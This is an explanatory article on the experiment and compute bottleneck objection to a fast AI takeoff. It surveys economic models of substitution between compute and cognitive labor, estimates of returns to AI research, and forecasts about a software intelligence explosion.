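# The experiment and compute bottleneck objection to a fast AI takeoff

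## What is the bottleneck objection, and who makes it?

The experiment and compute bottleneck objection is an argument against the prediction that artificial intelligence, once it can do the work of AI researchers, will improve itself far past human level within months. Supporters of the prediction call this a fast takeoff or an intelligence explosion. Objectors reply that research needs experiments, computer chips and physical tests as well as thought, and that AI will make thought abundant well before it makes the other inputs abundant. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones formalized the underlying idea in 2017. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, who worked at the research group Epoch AI, later used it to argue against the intelligence explosion.

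### The argument from copies

Training a frontier AI model takes far more chip time than running one copy of it, so a company that finishes a training run already has the chips to run a huge number of copies at once. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that this number is probably hundreds of thousands for a frontier model of that time, with each copy producing about ten words a second, and that it will probably reach many millions within a few years. More recently, Jason Li calculated in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* that the fast memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could support between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at the same time, or billions of agents that use efficient open models. By comparison, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do AI software research of any kind, and only a small minority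 of them work on the most advanced systems.

If each copy of an AI system can do a researcher's job, only chips limit the number of researchers. Better software loosens that limit by raising algorithmic efficiency. A given level of capability then takes less compute, so the same chips can run more copies, which look for further improvements. Forethought calls the possible result a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating because AI improves AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed. Epoch AI calls it a "software-only singularity".

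Forethought illustrates the loop with a toy model. One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers, which the two AIs finish in a month and a half. Every later doubling also takes three quarters as long as the one before. The series 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … adds up to eight months, at which point progress in the model becomes infinite. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. The outcome depends on whether the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce.

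The first AI systems able to do a researcher's whole job might also need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, Forethought notes, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand experts. It expects later efficiency gains to close that gap quickly.

### What copying leaves out

In the toy model, AIs are the only input needed to produce papers. The bottleneck objection is that copying AIs multiplies only cognitive labor, the thinking work of research, so beyond some point extra copies mostly wait for results. Testing an idea for a better training method requires training models, which takes experimental compute, the chip time that a company spends on testing ideas. If a million researchers share the chips that a thousand used to share, each gets a thousandth as much. The copies also run on chips that could have been used for experiments.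 Adding chips requires more factories and power stations, which take years to build. Outside computing, many ideas need trials on cells, patients or materials that no amount of thinking will shorten.

In the 2025 Epoch AI essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett give an example from outside AI. They took the 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that six could be done with abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six. The other four required work such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. The labels are their own guesses, and software research needs much less physical work than medicine does, so the example bears more on science in general than on AI improving AI, where the scarce input would be compute.

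### How high the ceiling is

How much a compute shortage would slow AI progress depends on how well additional cognitive labor can make up for it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to labor and σ is 0.5, a lab that minimizes its costs lowers its ratio of compute to labor by only 0.5%, because labor is a poor replacement for compute. Two inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

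The standard formula with a constant σ is:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is research output, K is compute, L is cognitive labor, and α is the weight on compute, a number between 0 and 1. The exponent ρ, which expresses σ in another form, is negative for complements, zero when σ is 1, and positive for substitutes.

Setting K = L = 1 today makes today's output 1 as well. If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, and ρ is negative, L^ρ is 1 divided by an ever larger number, so the labor term shrinks toward zero. Only α remains inside the brackets, and output levels off at α^(1/ρ). The results for α = 0.5 are as follows.

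| ρ | σ | Output with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times | With 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | about 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 23.6 | 32 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 1,000 | none |

At ρ = 0 the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), which with these numbers is the square root of labor, so output grows without limit as labor increases. The ceiling also depends on the weight α. At ρ = −0.4, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the ceiling from 5.7 to about 20.

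The four cases range from 1.8 to 3.2 with ten times the labor, and from 2 to 1,000 with a million times. It will therefore be hard to distinguish a low ceiling from no ceiling by observing laboratories that have grown modestly. The argument from copies concerns the much larger increases in labor at the far right of the table.

The ceiling also limits the pace of research, not the total amount. At 5.7 times today's pace, a decade of research takes 21 months; at 32 times, it takes less than four months. Someone who accepts that compute and labor are complements can still expect a couple of years of startlingly fast progress. To argue from the formula to a slow takeoff, the objector must assume either that σ is well below 1 or that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough to use up the one-time gain.

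Erdil and Barnett argue for a low value of σ. They borrow Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights, the formula then gives a ceiling of about 5. Erdil and Barnett conclude that with this much complementarity, a software-only singularity would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. However, they know of no good estimate for AI research and do not rule out a σ of 1 or more. Manufacturing is a weak guide to AI research, so 0.7 is mainly what an economist would guess before seeing any evidence on AI.

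### Skeptics who expect explosive growth

The objection's main proponents do not doubt that AI will become very powerful, although people often read the objection that way. Erdil and Besiroglu told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that they find an intelligence explosion implausible but still expect explosive economic growth. In his description of the episode, carried on Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Patel describes this growth as an economy that doubles every year or two.

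Besiroglu compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines contributed, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities all changed in the same period, and growth depended on the combination. Besiroglu likewise expects very smart AI to be one contributor among many.

Erdil and Besiroglu also think limited compute will delay full automation, as well as slow what follows it. Erdil guessed that AI able to do everything a remote worker does would arrive around 2045, and Besiroglu put it about five years, or 20%, sooner. Besiroglu estimated that training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude in roughly a decade, and that AI had gained one major ability, such as game playing or fluent language, for about every three orders of magnitude. Perhaps three or four more remained before data centers, power and chip factories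 took up a sizable share of world output.

In their essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett argue that AI could speed up economic growth without an intelligence explosion. They calculate that research and development accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in American labor productivity since 1988. Around half came from capital deepening, which means more equipment per worker. American businesses and institutions spend about 20 times as much on labor overall as on research labor. Erdil and Barnett argue that an AI able to replace researchers could also replace most other workers, and that replacing those other workers would bring the larger gain. The resulting larger economy would reinvest its output, including chips, and growth might reach ten times today's rate or more.

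Erdil and Barnett also concede that if researcher effort were the only input to AI research, a software-only singularity would be about as likely as not. They thus disagree with believers in a fast takeoff about the route AI progress will take. Believers think a decisive change could happen inside one company's data centers within months, while Erdil and Barnett expect waves of automation to disrupt labor markets and change public opinion years before AI transforms science.

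Erdil and Besiroglu left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, with Barnett as a third founder. Patel has invested in it. The founders forecast that most of the money from AI will come from automating ordinary jobs, and the company gives them a commercial stake in that view.

### Lambert's "lossy" self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, reaches a similar conclusion from daily practice. In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), he accepts that models have become central to building their successors. But an explosion also requires each generation to bring bigger gains than the last, with no friction building up in the loop. Lambert expects friction, and therefore a trend closer to linear than exponential.

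Part of the objection concerns the kind of research that machines can automate. AI agents are good at reducing a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best human researchers make many ideas work together across many measures. Lambert remembers the excitement over AutoML, a set of techniques for automatic model design, during a doctorate between 2017 and 2022, but AutoML never changed the researcher's job. Another part of the objection is that managers will keep deciding who gets compute, and Lambert doubts that any company will give AI models billions of dollars' worth of it to run experiments from end to end.

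The friction closest to the bottleneck objection is the difficulty of using many agents at once. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and a few people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but hardly anyone could think up 300 tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to propose the same solutions. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture. If a share s of a job has to run in sequence, n parallel workers speed up the whole job by a factor of 1/(s + (1 − s)/n), which can never exceed 1/s. This is the substitution formula with ρ = −1 and s in place of α, the most restrictive row of the table above. Epoch AI has studied a less rigid version, in which better technology gradually raises the limit on parallel work.

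Much of this friction comes from human supervisors, and the argument from copies supposes an AI that can replace them. Lambert answers that the models will soon have the same trouble finding useful work for so many agents. If they do not, the remaining friction is the time it takes to run experiments, which is Erdil and Barnett's point. Lambert's view had not changed by the autumn. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Lambert predicts superhuman engineers of large chip clusters within a few years, but models that are still not "dramatically different in nature". At about the same time, the futurist Ramez Naam also doubted a fast takeoff in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) and the power of large agent swarms in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026).

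### Those who expect a fast takeoff

Forethought lowers its estimates in response to the objection. Its main quantity is the returns to research effort, r, which is the percentage gain in efficiency that eventually follows from a 1% rise in research effort. With a fixed stock of chips, software progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. From past data, Forethought's best guess was that r is between 1 and 4. But laboratories were buying more chips throughout the period those data cover, and some of the progress may have come from the chips. Allowing for this, Forethought lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, so r could plausibly be above or below 1. It still considers a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely", chiefly because better software reduces the compute each experiment needs and because small experiments can often predict the results of large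 ones. Even with r at 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year if the first doubling took one month.

The boldest recent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough at research that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and lose all its human ones than have the best human team in the world and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group with the shortest timelines, had given only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher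 would arrive before 2029.

A report by the evaluation group METR on how much AI had sped up progress at Anthropic influenced them most. They derived a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI from it. Their model, on its most aggressive settings, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by that month. When they kept only the model's runs that matched the new figure, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler methods gave later dates. Extending the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027, and extending researchers' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Several of these simpler methods assume no further acceleration from automation, so someone who believes in compute bottlenecks could accept their dates and still dispute what happens afterwards.

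In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research, and that the step from a superhuman researcher to an AI that outperforms experts in every field may depend on data from other fields, which take time to collect. He also suspects that growth in experimental compute explains part of the acceleration METR saw. Others moved toward the AI Futures Project's view. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of reactions, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and wants a pause, and that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

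## Why might the tasks that are hardest to speed up set the pace?

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that when productivity rises quickly in some industries and hardly at all in others, the slow industries take up a growing share of the economy. His standard example was the string quartet, which takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

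Dominic Coey (2025) illustrates this bottleneck with an economy that makes only houses and code, which people want in equal numbers. Each of its 100 workers can make one unit of either in a year. At first, 50 build houses and 50 write code, so the economy produces 50 of each. If coders become ten times as productive, about nine of them can match the output of 91 builders, and output rises to about 91 of each. If they become a hundred times as productive, it rises to about 99. It can never pass 100, because every house still takes one worker a year. Building is the weak link, a necessary task that is hard to speed up and so limits total output. As coders become more productive, code becomes almost free and nearly all spending goes to houses.

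### Automation one task at a time

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, put Baumol's idea into a model of automation, with AI as its latest stage. Output requires a great many tasks, which are complements. Machines do a share β of them and people do the rest. With K machines, L workers and a general level of technology A, output is:

Y = A[β(K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)(L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ below 0

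This is the earlier substitution formula, except that β can now rise as machines take over more tasks. Spending divides between the two kinds of task as follows:

machine tasks / human tasks = (β/(1 − β))^(1 − ρ) × (K/L)^ρ

Suppose that σ is 0.5, so that ρ is −1, that machines do half the tasks, and that K equals L. Spending is then split evenly between the tasks machines do and the tasks people do. If the number of machines grows tenfold and nothing else changes, output rises by only 82%, and the machines' share of spending falls from 50% to 9%. The other 91% goes to the tasks people do.

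Further automation has the opposite effect, because it moves tasks from the expensive group to the cheap one. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The share of tasks left to people shrinks toward zero, but people still earn about two thirds of all income from them, and the economy settles into steady growth.

Research works the same way in the model. If AI automates some research tasks but automation then stops, research gets a one-time boost and long-run growth stays the same. If automation continues, a fixed number of human researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. With σ at 0.5 and 2% of the remaining tasks automated each year, effective research effort eventually grows by 4% a year with no added researchers, so growth is faster than it would have been but does not explode.

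### When growth explodes in the model

Aghion and colleagues also describe four cases in which growth explodes. In the mildest, the production of goods is fully automated. Output then equals the level of technology times the capital stock (A × K), and the growth rate rises without limit as technology improves, although output stays finite on any given date.

Full automation of research has a stronger effect. New ideas then arrive at the rate

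dA/dt = K × A^φ

where φ measures how much existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. More ideas raise output, higher output pays for more machines, and the machines do research. If φ is above 0, output becomes infinite at a finite date. The authors convey the intuition by putting A in place of K, which gives dA/dt = A^(1 + φ). With φ at 0.5 and A starting at 1, A reaches 4 after one unit of time and 400 after 1.9 units, and has no finite value at 2. With φ at −0.5 it takes two units of time to reach 4, and its growth rate keeps falling. The accumulation of machines matters a great deal here. If K stayed fixed, the original equation would produce accelerating growth only with φ above 1.

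An explosion can even occur while people still do many of the tasks, provided σ is at least 1. If σ is above 1, research can manage without people, and the accumulation of machines is enough for an explosion under fairly general conditions, even with no further automation. If σ is exactly 1, the outcome depends on how much machines have taken over. Let α be the automated share of tasks in making goods, b the automated share in research, and η the strength with which ideas raise output. Growth explodes if

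[η/(1 − α)] × [b/(1 − φ)] > 1

If α, b and φ are all one half, any η above one half is enough. Phil Trammell found a mistake in the published proof of this case. The corrected copy on Charles Jones's website refers readers to a valid proof, and the condition is unchanged. For σ below 1, the paper requires machines to take over every task.

The last case is closest to the argument from copies. An AI improves its own cognitive ability according to dA/dt = A^(1 + φ), where A now stands for that ability alone. Intelligence explodes if φ is above 0, which matches the condition that returns to research effort exceed 1. If physical tasks are essential to the economy, the direct effect on output may be modest. But if the superintelligence can also keep inventing better ways to do physical work, output explodes soon afterwards.

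An objector therefore cannot cite this model as proof that an explosion is impossible, but the authors doubt that the conditions for one will hold. AI may never master some essential task. New ideas may also become harder to find, which would make φ zero or negative. One reason is that human researchers have ever more to learn before they reach the frontier, a problem that an AI might escape. Another is that the easy discoveries are made first. Here the authors compare AI to a better fisherman, who "would not change what is in the pond".

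They also argue that natural laws limit how much some tasks can improve. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while thermodynamics leaves power plants little room to improve. If a superintelligence made most tasks infinitely productive, output would still depend on the few it could not improve. Their remaining objection is that companies would have little reason to pay for any step that still needs human researchers, because when inventions replace one another almost instantly, each is profitable for almost no time.

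### What free software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how much these weak links matter. They begin with an extreme case, in which AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, while everything else stays the same. Output rises once, by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the factor is 1/(1 − s). Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so free and unlimited software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which gives a gain of less than 1%. At a σ of 1 or more, making even one task infinitely productive would make output infinite.

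| Cost share of the tasks that become free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti set the share for all cognitive labor at one third. Jones has also used one half. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that the calculation with one half gives a gain of 19%, which matches a σ of 0.2.

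The choice of σ matters more than the choice of share. Jones and Tonetti take a σ of 0.3 from a survey of estimates for capital and labor, and argue that σ for tasks should be no higher, since businesses can also replace labor by moving whole tasks to machines. They also point out that computing's share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computers became vastly cheaper and more common. If computing were a good substitute for everything else, that share should have risen.

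The table shows only the immediate gain, because the formula assumes that no one changes jobs. In Coey's economy, free code doubles output because all the coders can switch to building houses. If they couldn't switch, free code would add nothing.

### Forecasts to 2040 and beyond

Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas, which produce more automation. In their slower scenario, machines keep improving at the historical pace of American business as a whole. Growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% above the old trend. In the faster scenario, machines in every industry improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Growth reaches 9.6% a year in 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

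Jones has since produced figures showing faster growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), the slides for a May 2026 talk, he put growth in the fast scenario at 13% by 2040. He summarized that growth could explode, "but slowly".

The slower scenario is close to explosive growth. In the model, growth explodes if a measure of how strongly it feeds on itself exceeds 1. The measure is 0.95 in the slower scenario and 2.06 in the faster one. By Jones and Tonetti's approximation, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.4 with the other inputs unchanged would push the slower scenario past the threshold. The historical data are also rough, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to judge, decade by decade, which tasks machines had taken over.

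Peter McCluskey replied on his blog Bayesian Investor in July 2026 that even the fast scenario is too slow, and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti name several jobs that people will probably keep for decades, such as running a kindergarten classroom and rewiring a renovated building. McCluskey expects general-purpose robots to arrive around 2030, and AI to outperform people by about then at whichever of these jobs growth depends on. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, so they would show almost nothing of this change. He also says σ "ceases to matter" once the weak links are no longer human labor. But σ would matter just as much if energy were the scarce input. A better argument is that an economy can build power stations much faster than it can raise workers.

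Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the structure of the model. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would have every reason to aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also doesn't separate AI research from other research, so it cannot represent an AI that improves itself. And it has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them. Still, the self-improvement that the model leaves out is what believers in a fast takeoff care about, so the simulations are better evidence about the whole economy than about AI companies.

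Coey also warns in the earlier essay that slow growth doesn't necessarily mean the world has barely changed. As code becomes cheap, its share of spending falls, so even enormous improvements in coding eventually add almost nothing to measured growth. Whole industries could still change beyond recognition in the meantime. Coey even argues that people could become massively richer while growth stagnates, but concedes in a footnote that this depends on how people's tastes change with income, or on statistics that miss new and better products. The claim about industries requires neither condition. AI development is one such industry, so it could advance rapidly while the economy around it grows slowly.

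### Cells, patients and waiting

Scientific research also has weak links, many of them physical. In an Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett judged that eight of medical scientists' tasks need more than reasoning. Some of the eight are physical, but they also include planning and directing studies, much of which an AI agent could do from a computer. In the same essay, they had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations in a way that separates computer work from work that requires someone to be present. By that sorting, much of the research still involved handling physical things.

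Much of this work takes a fixed amount of calendar time. McCarty writes in *Levers for Biological Progress* that inserting new DNA into cells, a routine procedure in molecular biology, takes up to a week because each of its several steps lasts between a few hours and a day. Human cells divide about once a day, so growing one cell into a million takes about 20 days. A million AI biologists could start more cultures if they had the laboratory space, but each culture would still take about 20 days.

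The waiting adds up when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Ten one-month animal studies run in sequence take ten months. A laboratory could save time by running every possible follow-up at once, but with two possible outcomes per study, covering all ten rounds would require 1,023 studies instead of ten. Trials in people are slower still. Finding out whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years takes ten years, unless an earlier sign reliably predicts the outcome.

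Equipment also causes delays, because someone has to build it, deliver it and find the fault when it doesn't work. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory needed six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment.

AI could shorten some of these delays and also reduce the number of tests. With a good enough simulation, researchers could rule out most of the drugs that would fail before making them. McCarty hopes for such a "virtual cell" but thinks biologists must run many more real experiments before they can build one. They cannot yet reliably predict whether a common bacterium will make a working protein from a plant gene.

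Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts most of these limits but still expects very rapid progress. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that powerful AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biology and medicine into five to ten. He argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology, and that they are limited mostly by talent. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for some 25 years before anyone turned it into a gene-editing tool. Better drugs would also need shorter trials, because researchers need fewer patients to detect a large effect than a small one.

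Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very skeptical of 100 years in one, although the average speed would be about the same. This is because experiments impose a delay that no amount of intelligence can remove, but many of them can run in parallel once they are under way. Such a delay limits research less than a permanent ceiling on its pace would. However, the optimism is based on well-known successes, which exclude good ideas that failed for lack of an experiment.

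These physical limits do not by themselves slow down software research. A company testing a new training method has to wait for chips, but not for cells to divide or patients to recover. AI could therefore in principle improve enormously within a year in which medicine completed a handful of trials.

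## Could millions of AI researchers make fast progress on a fixed stock of chips?

### When thinking is the only input

Software research avoids the long waits of medicine, but ideas for better software may still become harder to find. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried to measure how quickly this happens. They used a standard equation from growth economics, in which efficiency A grows at the rate

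(1/A) × dA/dt = θA^(−β)E^λ

E is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent β measures how much harder research becomes as efficiency rises. If β is 0.5, a fourfold gain in efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort produces. The exponent λ measures how much progress is lost when researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 1, nothing is lost. If λ is 0.4, ten times as many researchers make progress only 2.5 times as fast, and a million times as many make progress about 250 times as fast.

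Suppose AI does all the research. On a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI copies is proportional to efficiency, and so is research effort, which gives E = cA. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* works through this case. Substituting cA for E gives a growth rate of θc^λ × A^(λ − β), which rises with A only if λ > β. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β, so this is the earlier condition that r must exceed 1. When it holds, A becomes infinite at a finite date.

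The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test each change before adopting it. Erdil and colleagues estimated a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, so r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is below the threshold of 1, but not by enough to rule out a value above it. The slowdown would also be gentle with r this close to the threshold. At these values, the growth rate falls by about 6% each time efficiency doubles, and after a thousandfold gain it is still more than half its starting value.

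However, Erdil and colleagues measured effort on Stockfish by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Tests are experiments, so 0.83 is closer to a return on experiments than a return on thinking. It is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the amount of thinking multiplied while the number of experiments stayed fixed.

For four other fields they had just one average rate of software progress each, and they measured effort by counting the authors of papers.

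| Field | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and that estimate is weakly supported because Erdil and colleagues inferred the rate of progress from another paper's statement that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. The figures for vision and reinforcement learning measure how little compute or data a system needs for training, which isn't quite the same as how many copies a chip can run. Still, all five estimates are well above the 0.25 to 0.32 that researchers have found for the whole American economy.

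A more recent estimate for language models is also near the threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. This shortcut can be inaccurate. For Stockfish, it would have given 2.4 instead of 0.83.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues against treating enough mediocre researchers as equal to one brilliant one. In his model, an explosion requires software to improve in both efficiency, which supplies more copies of the AI researchers, and capability, which lets them take on more of the tasks. He estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability. Both exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations, so the model puts the odds of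 an explosion at about even. Those odds don't account for the bottleneck objection, because the model covers only the chips that run AI researchers and expressly leaves out experiments.

### Adding experiments

In a model that includes experiments, effort depends on experimental compute K and cognitive labor L, combined by the substitution formula given earlier. K stays fixed while L grows in proportion to A. Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out when growth explodes under these assumptions in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

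If σ is below 1, effort levels off at its ceiling. As efficiency keeps rising, each further gain is harder to find, and effort can no longer grow to offset this. Growth can accelerate only if β is negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

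If σ is exactly 1, effort has no ceiling but grows only as L^(1 − α), where α is again the weight on compute. The condition becomes (1 − α) × r > 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put α at about two thirds, which is their guess at compute's share of research spending. With that value, r would have to exceed 3, and none of their estimates of r is that high.

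If σ is above 1, labor can eventually substitute for experiments. Effort then grows in proportion to L, and the condition is again that r exceeds 1.

An example shows how much these cases differ. Suppose that AI multiplies cognitive labor by 1,000 on the day it takes over research, that no work is duplicated (λ = 1), that β is two thirds and that α is one half. Then r is 1.5, which is enough for an explosion if experiments don't matter. The table gives the growth rate of efficiency as a multiple of today's.

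| | On the first day | After a tenfold gain in efficiency | After a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experiments needed | 1,000 | 2,200 | 10,000 |
| σ = 2 | 270 | 550 | 2,500 |
| σ = 1 | 32 | 22 | 10 |
| σ = 0.7 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

At a σ of 1 the loop slows down, so this isn't an explosion in the strict sense, but progress is still ten times as fast as today after software has become a thousand times as efficient. In practice, the difference between a σ of 1 and a σ of 0.7 matters much more than whether progress at a σ of about 1 counts as an explosion.

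### Erdil and Barnett's evidence

Erdil and Barnett claim, without showing the calculation, that a σ of 0.7 would end the loop before efficiency had risen tenfold. The bottom row also helps explain this claim. In the example, a thousand times the labor raises effort only about 4.5-fold, and a tenfold gain in efficiency makes the next gain 4.6 times as hard to find, so progress is back to today's pace by then. If software now improves about 3.5-fold a year, the tenfold gain would take around eleven months, so even this "fizzle" would begin with about a year of unusually fast progress.

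Erdil and Barnett's more direct evidence comes from the history of AI. Writing for Epoch AI, they point out that among the kinds of software they have studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each at about three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter, but admit that it can't show whether experiments and thought are complements. Money and talented people also poured into AI over the same years, and they could have driven both trends.

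Erdil and Barnett also argue that researchers have already automated much of their work without setting off an explosion. Software libraries took over much of the programming, language models now write code, and laboratory machines have replaced manual work, yet the gains were modest. They read this as a sign that research tasks are complements. That seems right, but it is weak evidence about what happens once AI can do all the thinking. In Aghion, Jones and Jones's model, complementary tasks rule out an explosion only until machines can do all of them, so someone who expects a fast takeoff would also have predicted modest gains so far.

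### Copies and experiments share the same chips

Treating K as fixed favors the argument from copies, because the AI researchers also need chips to run. With σ below 1, the ceiling on effort is proportional to K. If a company uses half of its experimental chips to run more researchers, a ceiling of five times today's effort drops to two and a half times.

A sensible company would stop well before that point. Once it has plenty of AI researchers, an extra chip is more useful for running an experiment than for running another researcher. Better software also eases the trade-off, since the same number of copies then needs fewer chips. But the trade-off has begun to matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 report from OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1% or less,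 and it cannot grow 100-fold again.

### Can better software stretch the experiments?

Tom Davidson's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) answers the objection point by point. In one reply, he challenges the assumption that K is fixed. He says that research needs experiments rather than compute as such, and that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

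If he is right, experiments are no longer a bottleneck in the model, because their number grows in proportion to A, just as the number of AI researchers does. Doubling both inputs doubles effort whatever the value of σ, so effort is again proportional to A, and the condition for an explosion goes back to r > 1.

Skeptics answer that experiments on models of a given ability soon stop being informative. To improve the best models, researchers need near-frontier experiments, which are a sizeable fraction of the size of the largest current training run. Davidson gives the example of an experiment that uses 1% of a company's compute. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can run depends on the ratio of its research compute to the compute in its largest training run. Whitfill and Wu explain that better algorithms don't change this ratio because they make the experiments and the training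 run more effective to the same degree. Their estimates of σ fall on opposite sides of 1 depending on whether they count compute or near-frontier experiments.

Davidson responds that this argument also implies algorithmic progress should have slowed over the previous ten years, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips and near-frontier experiments became scarcer. Yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good point, but it depends on the worldwide total of chips. A company that spends a hundred times as much on each model can still run 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the model's size, by spending half as much again. The number of AI researchers also grew a lot in those years, which could have hidden a slowdown.

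He also doubts that researchers need near-frontier experiments if they can learn the same things from smaller and smaller ones. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to extrapolate, such as predicting large runs from experiments a thousandth of the size, multiplies the number of useful experiments only once and doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. For the loop to keep going, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, predicting from experiments a ten-thousandth of the size, then a millionth.

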